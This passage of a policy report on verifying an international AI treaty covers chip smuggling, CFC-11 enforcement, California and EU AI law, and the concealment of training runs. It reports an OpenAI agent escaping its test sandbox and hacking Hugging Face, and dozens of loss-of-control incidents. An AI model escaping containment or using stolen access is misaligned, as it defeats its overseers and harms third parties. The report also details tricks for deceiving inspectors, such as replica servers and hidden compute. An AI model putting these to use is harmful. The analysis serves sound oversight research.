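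Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more export control staff. Norway also tightened its law. The Norwegian police reported that companies in other CoCom countries had made similar sales, which suggests that the problem went well beyond one dishonest toolmaker. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. That is plausible, but the submarines were already becoming quieter before the machines arrived, so nobody can say how much difference the machines made.

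### A banned gas in the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010. One CFC, CFC-11, makes polyurethane foam expand into insulation. Reported world production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006.

According to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*, Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, noticed in 2014 that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was not falling as it should. He checked for laboratory mistakes and then spent years ruling out other explanations.

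CFC-11 lasts for decades and breaks down mostly in the stratosphere, so scientists can estimate emissions from the amount in the air. In its simplest form, the calculation is

E = ΔB + B/L

E is the gas's emissions over a year, B is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔB is the change in B over that year, and L is the gas's average lifetime, about 57.5 years. If B falls more slowly than expected, either emissions have risen or something in the stratosphere has changed.

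Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Using a model, they estimated that emissions rose from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. Changes in the stratosphere could mean the actual increase was as little as half that.

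The evidence strongly suggested that CFC-11 emissions had increased. The gap between CFC-11 levels in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, which suggested a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues considered leaks from old foam, but the leakage rate would have had to double over 15 years to explain the increase. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

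A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, used measurements from South Korea and Japan to find out where the emissions came from. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that the team traced 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Yearly emissions there were about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The team could not identify individual factories, and much of the world has no monitoring stations close enough to have detected the rest of the increase.

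Foam traps most of the CFC-11 that goes into it, so production must have been far larger than emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme's page *CFC-11* gives the treaty experts' estimate of 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes of undisclosed production between 2007 and 2019. Legal production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

### What Chinese officials knew

Atmospheric measurements can show that someone made CFC-11, but not who allowed it. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) provided some of the missing evidence by contacting foam companies in China. *Blowing It* (EIA, 2018) reports that eighteen companies in ten provinces used the chemical. The EIA gave the Chinese government a list of suspected producers. Later tests on foam from three companies found CFC-11 in every sample.

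Provincial officials already knew about the problem. Local inspectors found in 2015 that one Shandong company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 in less than a year. In 2017, a year before Montzka's findings appeared, the head of compliance at Shandong's environmental office wrote in a trade journal that many firms in the province had illegally bought or used it. He blamed cheap production and the low risk of punishment.

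Some local officials may have helped the firms. Staff at a factory in Hebei told the EIA that they received warnings of central government inspections and hid their materials. Scientific American reports similar boasts about calls from municipalities. The people making these claims were breaking the law, and some may have wanted to impress a potential customer, but the claims fit the earlier evidence of local governments protecting polluters.

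There is no comparable evidence that China's top leaders ordered or approved the production, though the country's environment ministry resisted the scientific findings. In May 2019 a centre under the ministry called large-scale use of CFC-11 "impossible", as Hou (2019) reported in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*. The centre relied on an industry association's calculation that sales of legal foaming agents matched the amount of foam produced. But a company hiding illegal purchases from the government has little reason to report them to an industry association.

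Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, raised a better objection. He argued that 7,000 tonnes of emissions would imply tens of thousands of tonnes of illegal use, and asked who could be using so much. Caixin put the implied use at about 70,000 tonnes a year, more than China's quota for the main legal alternative. The treaty's experts nevertheless estimated undisclosed production worldwide at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year for 2013–2018, and the top of that range matches Caixin's figure.

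On this evidence, the production was a violation that Beijing had forbidden but lower levels of government tolerated to some extent. The ministry's denials could reflect ignorance, embarrassment or an honest dispute about the numbers, so they do not show that it had known all along.

### The crackdown

The Chinese government was acting against illegal production even while it disputed the scale. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the Chinese government wrote, describes inspections of 1,172 companies in 2018. Officials fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $33,000 each. They also demolished three illegal production sites in 2018 and 2019, one of them behind a seafood workshop. Clare Perry of the EIA told Cooling Post, a trade publication, that the three sites were too small to explain the experts' estimates.

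The government could monitor the raw material much more easily than it could find workshops that could move. Producers make CFC-11 mainly from carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 Chinese plants generated as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 in two-week shifts and began requiring automatic monitoring.

Penalties for users also increased. The EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* describes a case in which the authorities fined an insulation company 700,000 yuan and confiscated 1.4 million yuan of profit. A similar company that expected to keep 1.4 million yuan if it escaped, and to lose only the fine if caught, would still have reason to cheat unless the chance of being caught and punished exceeded two in three. This calculation leaves out prison and damage to the owner's reputation, both of which could matter more than the fine.

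By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017, and global emissions were back to roughly their 2008–2012 average. About 60% of the global fall probably came from eastern China, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. Beijing's enforcement is the most obvious explanation, but some producers may have stopped before the scandal became public, since emissions of two related chemicals in the region had started falling a year or two before those of CFC-11. The foam they made will continue to leak CFC-11 for decades.

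### Whether AI training leaves a trace

The three cases came to light in different ways.

| Case | Who noticed first | What supported the suspicion | Time until public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taifun's CFC imports | A customer | Laboratory tests of the product | Up to about three years |
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | An employee of an intermediary | A Norwegian police investigation | More than four years |
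| CFC-11 production | An atmospheric scientist | Regional measurements and undercover enquiries | About 11 years, if production began in 2007 |

The CFC-11 violation was the only one that no firm could hide, but it took the longest to come out. Small amounts of new CFC-11 were hard to distinguish from leaks from old foam, and scientists took years to become confident about the larger increase. The customer and the employee had much less data than the scientists, but each knew which company to name.

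AI training is unlikely to leave evidence as good as CFC-11 in the air. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does every other kind of computing. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 160 might need around 200 kilowatts with its servers and cooling, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Nobody could pick that out from a satellite image or a national electricity total. A very large data centre would be easier to find, but its heat would not show whether it was training a prohibited model or running a permitted one.

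Chip production is a closer parallel to carbon tetrachloride, because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could add up the chips those companies had delivered and subtract those in declared data centres and those verifiably destroyed. Any remainder would need an explanation, even if every importer's papers looked correct. But the records would have to be extremely accurate. If a country had a million chips and could not account for 0.1% of them, the missing 1,000 would be enough for six clusters of 160. The method would also miss a prohibited run on declared chips.

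A company that sold access to an illegal model would give investigators something to test, as the foam makers did. If the model were far more capable than the company's declared computing power could explain, investigators would have reason to inspect the company. The company might say, sometimes truthfully, that it had found a more efficient training method. A firm that used such a model only internally, to design products or trade shares, would not have to give outsiders any access to it.

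## What AI firms and chip traders do under today's rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026, a California law on frontier AI took effect, and the European Union began to enforce its rules for the most capable models. How companies respond to these rules is the nearest available evidence of how they would behave under an AI treaty, because a treaty would cover the same chips and many of the same laboratories.

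### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has twice tried to estimate the scale of chip smuggling. In October 2023, it predicted that smugglers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they set out to (CNAS 2023). It based this on how easily someone could buy chips discreetly in other countries and take them into China, and on how well exporters and the US Commerce Department policed sales. CNAS said the number would ideally be in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

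A later estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist was much higher, with smugglers taking between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 and a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.3 billion and 10,000 chips about $310 million.

The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Grunewald and Fist combined open-source evidence with a probabilistic model, which gives each uncertain input a spread of plausible values and calculates a spread of totals. The median is a best guess and could change a lot if one input were wrong. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also argues that smuggling should be expected, because American chips perform better than those legally available in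 China, come in larger quantities and run more mature software, and because earlier smuggling of American technology rarely led to penalties. These are good reasons to believe that smuggling is common, but they don't show whether the number of chips is closer to 10,000 or 300,000.

Other evidence suggests that the low end, at least 10,000 chips, is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, notes that three American news outlets found widespread smuggling in 2024. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives describes deals in H100s worth more than $100 million. A deal of that size would cover about 3,200 chips, so it would take a little over three such deals to account for 10,000 chips and more than 90 to account for 300,000.

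The rules have also changed since 2024. Washington had already widened the controls in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Epoch AI thinks both steps increased the incentive to smuggle. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the rules for the H200, an improved version of the H100. It began to consider export licences for China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Legal sales should take business away from smugglers of that chip, so the 2024 estimate is a poor guide to the market now.

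### Servers that were only for show

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. An updated indictment on 8 December added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports prosecutors' claim that Shao placed orders through his own companies to hide that the real buyers were customers in China and a Singapore company called Megaspeed. *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (PBS News, 2026) also describes him as acting for Megaspeed.

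The servers allegedly went to China while replicas stayed behind for US inspectors to see. Nobody has proved this in court. One defendant, an American citizen, is awaiting trial, and the authorities have not caught the other two.

Allen's testimony describes an earlier version of the same trick, which the news site The Information uncovered in December 2024. Smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. Both methods exploit inspectors who check what a server looks like. Inspectors could detect a replica by having it run a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time. Giving less notice of inspections would also help, since duplicating labels takes a while.

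Other smugglers used simpler disguises. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The department alleged that people working in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty.

Resellers and third countries matter because a manufacturer can often sell lawfully to a firm in Singapore or Malaysia when it could not sell to one in China. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect because they underestimate how well different tactics work together. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require exporters to use approved shipping companies, with digital documents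 that are harder to forge. These measures would strengthen control over the first sale, which the exporting government knows most about. They would do less against a scheme that included the manufacturer's own staff, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

### What Beijing wanted

Allen told Congress that China was "betting that its network of smugglers and shell companies" would find gaps in American enforcement, which comes close to accusing the Chinese state of running the trade. The public evidence supports a weaker claim. Prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems. If so, organisations close to the state wanted the chips, but a military supplier can buy on the black market without instructions from the top leadership. The Korea Times also describes Megaspeed's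 former head as a suspected Chinese spy, without explaining why.

There is also some evidence of official opposition. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had begun strict checks at major ports for Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones. Beijing had its own reason to discourage imports, because it was pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. These reports are consistent with a government that tolerated smuggling when it needed the chips and became less tolerant once it wanted to protect its own industry. They do not establish what individual leaders knew.

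China never agreed to the American controls, so a Chinese official who ignores a shipment of smuggled chips is not tolerating a violation in the sense used here. The trade shows what smugglers can do, but it is very weak evidence of whether China would keep a treaty it had signed.

The case is more informative about the United States. The American government set this limit, told companies on its soil to keep it and sent inspectors to check. If the indictment is accurate, employees of an American manufacturer broke the limit anyway. Under a treaty with the same limit, this would count as a violation that the government had forbidden. A foreign government that saw only the flow of chips might reasonably have wondered whether Washington was allowing it.

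### California's first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training. SB 53 doesn't ban training, but it requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars of property. Developers must follow their framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they do.

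The law thus lets companies write many of their own rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach, arguing that companies have most of the technical expertise and that the state still lacks the evidence to write good rules. They also think California needs stronger ways to assess models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

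The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal scheme for classifying dangers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards at that level, such as measures to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have applied them.

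OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had found no such autonomy in this model, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

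The dispute resembles those over the Soviet navy's tanks and the CIA's replica bomb, except that OpenAI had written the rule it was interpreting. That weakens its defence, because it could have amended its framework before it released the model, whereas a government agency may be bound by bad wording that diplomats agreed years earlier.

In September the Midas Project made a second set of accusations. By then OpenAI had published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers four categories of risk. It sets out three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where the company calls its approach exploratory. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.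 The older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for one of the four categories, loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices meet the legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company some discretion. It says OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But it also states that OpenAI reviews its risk tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Outsiders cannot tell from the published safety reports whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately or not at all.

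No court has ruled on either set of accusations. In February the attorney general's office would not even confirm whether it was investigating.

### A hack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Nobody at the company had told the agent to do this, so OpenAI was itself a principal whose agent had acted without approval. Under a treaty, an AI agent with access to a data centre could similarly start a prohibited run that its developer had not asked for.

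SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the hack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The state's governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring the rest of the industry.

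Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the case relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring signs, in the weeks before the hack, that its agents had been getting out. The central charge, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

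OpenAI's spokesman said that California's suit, filed after the Hugging Face hack, singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also promised to keep working with Attorney General Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

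A complaint presents one side's case, and "lost control" could mean anything from a trivial slip to a serious escape. The figure of 80 is still informative because OpenAI reportedly supplied it. If the account of the subpoenas is right, the state learned how many incidents there were but could not find out what happened in most of them.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. These would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation, although courts can count violations in other ways. He also wants an order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company far more.

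In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to be strengthened, having lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the company might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and might also benefit from rules that held back its competitors. Leading companies could support a treaty for the same mix of reasons.

### Brussels begins to ask questions

The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 in a way that matters for a treaty, because it requires companies to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn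 from the market. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After reports of further incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that AI companies should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the new powers. The only publicly known actions so far are questions and warnings,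 with no known fine.

That is partly deliberate. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice", and notes that most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers to fix a problem during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This may reduce a danger faster than a long lawsuit would. But the public may never learn whether the company had broken the law, and other governments would learn little about how often companies do.

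The office is also small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have nearly 140 technical staff for each evaluator.

Like Bonta, the Commission has also used laws not written for AI developers. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images from X's AI tool, Grok, appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A state that implements an AI treaty through one narrow statute may also need broad laws like these, since the statute's drafters may well not have foreseen the first serious incident.

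### Promises a company can rewrite

AI companies have also made promises that no law requires. In February 2026 Anthropic, another leading American developer, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. Anthropic changed its policy in public, which is different from breaking a legal duty or secretly ignoring a policy still in force. Critics can still fairly object that a promise to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it when pausing becomes expensive.

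| Commitment | Who writes it | Can the company change it? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | EU legislators | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The company | Yes, but it must follow the version in force | $1 million per violation |
| Voluntary policy | The company | Yes | None for changing it |

The last two rows can overlap. A promise in a company's SB 53 framework is binding until the company amends it. Bonta's lawsuit also treats OpenAI's general safety assurances as deceptive, so a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it misleads people. Laws can also change. EU legislators have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 at the earliest. Those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

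*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model, and eleven scored zero. The scores measure what companies had disclosed, so a firm with excellent security would do badly if it disclosed little about it. They are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how many promises the companies broke.

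Anthropic's argument about competitors would be much weaker under a treaty that bound those competitors too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in September for government help coordinating an international slowdown treaty with China. Either company might still violate such a treaty, since a firm that wants a limit on everyone can gain by exceeding it alone.

### Heavier penalties and closer monitoring

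Today's fines are small compared with what a frontier model can earn. A hypothetical company with yearly revenue of $20 billion might gain $500 million by breaking a rule. The maximum SB 53 fine is $1 million per violation, which would not deter the company even if the state caught and punished every violation. A fine at the EU's 3% ceiling would be $600 million, which would deter the company only if it expected the authorities to catch and punish more than about 83% of violations. If they also recalled the model, the company would lose the whole gain, as it would if a prohibited model were deleted under a treaty, and a rate of just over 45% would be enough to deter it.

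Heavier penalties work only on people whom a government can reach. Chip smugglers already face prison under American law, yet two of the three defendants in the Super Micro case are at large. A treaty could oblige China, Singapore and every other party to stop the trade and prosecute those who ran it, so there may be less smuggling under a treaty than there is now. But worldwide limits on chips would also raise the price of illegal ones, which would attract new smugglers. Nobody can tell from the American record which effect would be larger.

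Closer monitoring would probably help more with the laboratories. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that a Californian bill would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked whether OpenAI assigned the missing risk tiers and read the reports of the 80 incidents without waiting for a subpoena. Auditors would not end arguments about what a rule means, and the example of the local governments that bought off their pollution monitors suggests that AI companies should not pay their own auditors.

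The accusations against OpenAI do not show how often frontier developers would secretly train prohibited models. None involves a hidden training run, but developers have little reason to hide one under SB 53 or the EU's rules, because neither caps the size of a run. The accusations also do not show that OpenAI complies less than its rivals. A persistent watchdog and a state attorney general have scrutinised it, and it publishes enough for both to find fault with. A company that disclosed less might face fewer accusations even if it broke more rules.

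## How far a hidden AI project could go without its government's help

There is no public record of anyone secretly training a frontier model to get around a legal limit, so the best guide to how far such a project could get is what it would need: chips, electricity, a site, skilled staff, money and secrecy. A state-backed project can get help with all of these from customs officers, police and counter-intelligence, whereas a project hidden from its own government has to avoid their attention as well as that of foreign inspectors and spies.

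### The compute calculation

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so a developer who keeps it 40% busy gets about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow for a new model, then takes

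10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

or 29 days on 1,000 chips. The earlier figure of 73 days on 160 chips came from Scher and colleagues' assumption of less precise arithmetic and busier chips, which makes each chip two and a half times as fast. At the slower speed, 160 chips need about six months.

The table uses the slower speed, a price of $30,000 per chip and 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. The draft requires monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

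| Chips | Price of the chips | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $480,000 | 20 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 160 | $4.8 million | 200 kW | 2 days | 6 months | 50 years |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 1.25 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 12.5 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 125 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

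A hidden project with a thousand chips could exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month, but it would have far too few chips to reach the frontier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, puts frontier development at close to hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A cluster of 100,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some 300 times the draft's limit. The hidden project would need 25 years to do the same. Since dozens of models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, a run that barely exceeded the limit might produce nothing the world did not already have.

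A hidden project would be more worrying if it started from a strong model trained before the treaty. The draft treaty bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, and 160 chips would reach that level in 18 days.

Much verification research is also aimed at larger runs than these. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the draft allows.

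### What a government can provide

Chips are the main expense, but the 1,000 that a hidden project would need are less than 0.1% of one year's supply. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A state can reassign chips it already owns, order more from a domestic manufacturer or tell customs to let a shipment through. A hidden private project has to deceive the seller or the customs service, or find people willing to break the law with it. The smuggling described earlier suggests that this is possible, at least while governments disagree about whether the trade should stop.

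Renting chips would cost much less than buying them. At an assumed $3 each, 694,000 chip-hours would cost about $2 million. But the cloud company would know how many chips its customer had used and for how long, whereas a chip seller would know only about the sale.

The 29-day run would use roughly 870 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost only $87,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Getting the grid connection would be harder, depending on the size of the cluster. The run's 1.25 megawatts is about what a thousand American homes use on average, and a utility would supply that much to many ordinary businesses without asking many questions. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 125 megawatts, which involves grid planners, a substation and probably public permits. A state can put such a site inside a military base and keep the paperwork secret, but a company acting alone can't do either.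 Concealing a building in unusual ways would also require specialist contractors, who might report it.

A state can also find the money more easily, because a defence budget can absorb $30 million. A large AI company can afford it too, but its accountants would have to record the purchase under some description, and auditors could ask where the machines were. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to other checks, because a determined violator can forge documents.

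Staff are harder to conceal than money. A state can vet the people on a secret project, watch them and prosecute anyone who talks. A company can dismiss or sue employees who talk, but an employee who objects to the project can report it to a regulator that would welcome the information.

An intelligence agency or military unit that hides a project from its own leaders falls between the two. It may already have chips, a classified site, a secret budget and staff sworn to secrecy, as Lohmann and the CIA's chemists had in their time. It can turn away an ordinary police officer. But it would have trouble refusing a minister who knew what to ask, and it can't command customs or other agencies without telling somebody there.

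These comparisons suggest a rough limit on the size of a hidden project. A company might hide 1,000 chips from its government for the months it would take to buy and install them and finish a run. Ten thousand chips would cost $300 million and involve many more suppliers, and hiding that many probably requires either an agency with its own classified facilities or officials who ignore the project. It is hard to see how anyone could build a 100,000-chip site without the government noticing. Nobody has tested these limits, and they would be different for a company that already owns a large data centre.

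### Which checks depend on an honest government

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because improvements in distributed training could let several small sites work as one large one. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, confirming where each one is and who owns it.

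The sample size depends on how many chips are missing. In the earlier example, a country could not account for 1,000 of its million chips. Inspectors who picked 3,000 serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' records and asked to see those chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. If only 160 were missing, they would have to check nearly 19,000 for the same chance. They would also need identifiers that nobody could copy onto another chip, and they would have to investigate innocent losses. Chips sold before the treaty would be the weak point, because their records may be incomplete.

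Other evidence is more useful to the violator's own government than to foreigners.

| Evidence | If the government is looking for the project | If the government is protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Officials can compare the records of makers, importers and owners | Makers' records abroad remain useful, but customs and ownership records may be false |
| Power data | Police can get one customer's meter readings | Foreigners have to rely on satellite images and other outside signs |
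| Cloud records | An honest provider can name the customer and the hours used | The government can order a domestic provider to falsify or withhold them |
| Inspections | Officials can search a suspected site without warning | Foreign inspectors need permission to enter |
| Staff | Employees can report to their own regulator | Employees risk surveillance and punishment |
| Foreign intelligence | Another state can pass on a tip | Spies can still look, but counter-intelligence works against them |

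In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sketches an arrangement that combines several of these. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint US–Chinese technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access where the evidence suggested a breach. This should work well against a company whose government enforces the law. A government that wanted to cheat could choose not to enforce it, and the joint body would then depend on its own inventories and monitoring. Daley adds that a real agreement would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. Without that help, a company could rent chips abroad, where its own government has no power to demand the records.

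A private violator also faces checks that would be worthless against a state. Baker and colleagues assumed that a government might get chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to collude, which rules out most of the usual ways of gaining assurance. When only one company is cheating, the others can usually tell the truth about it. For instance, a regulator that trusts the manufacturer can work out how hard chips have been running by reading their built-in performance counters, instead of installing separate sensors.

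But some defences may be too weak even for this easier job. Baker and colleagues want chips to sign a record of what they have run, using security features that some chips already have in limited form. They warn that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high-level certification. A violator with physical possession of the chips may not need a state's resources to do something similar.

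### Misuse inside a declared data centre

A laboratory with a large lawful data centre already has chips, power, a site and staff. Inspectors know where its machines are, so chip tracking and satellite images would not reveal a prohibited run. To detect one, inspectors have to establish what the machines are doing.

In compute accounting, the operator declares its jobs and inspectors check whether those jobs explain all the available chip-hours. Sensors could show that the chips used more power than the declared work required, or that the work took suspiciously long. Inspectors could also repeat random parts of a declared job on trusted machines and compare the results. Repeating the work would expose a false description of a declared job, but would not reveal an undeclared one.

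Accounting for chip-hours is more likely to expose a hidden training run in a small data centre than in a large one. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would use just under 1% of them. In a data centre with 5,000 chips, the same run would use 19%. If inspectors could account for chip-hours to within 5%, a figure assumed here for illustration, they would detect the run in the smaller centre but not in the larger one. Baker and colleagues say that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small undeclared share of computing. Under the draft agreement, however, using even a small share of the computing in the largest data centres could be a violation.

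How much uncertainty to accept is partly a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspections created opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Governments negotiating an AI treaty might similarly accept some unexplained computing if they believed a rival state could not build a frontier model with it, but this would leave room for smaller unauthorised violations.

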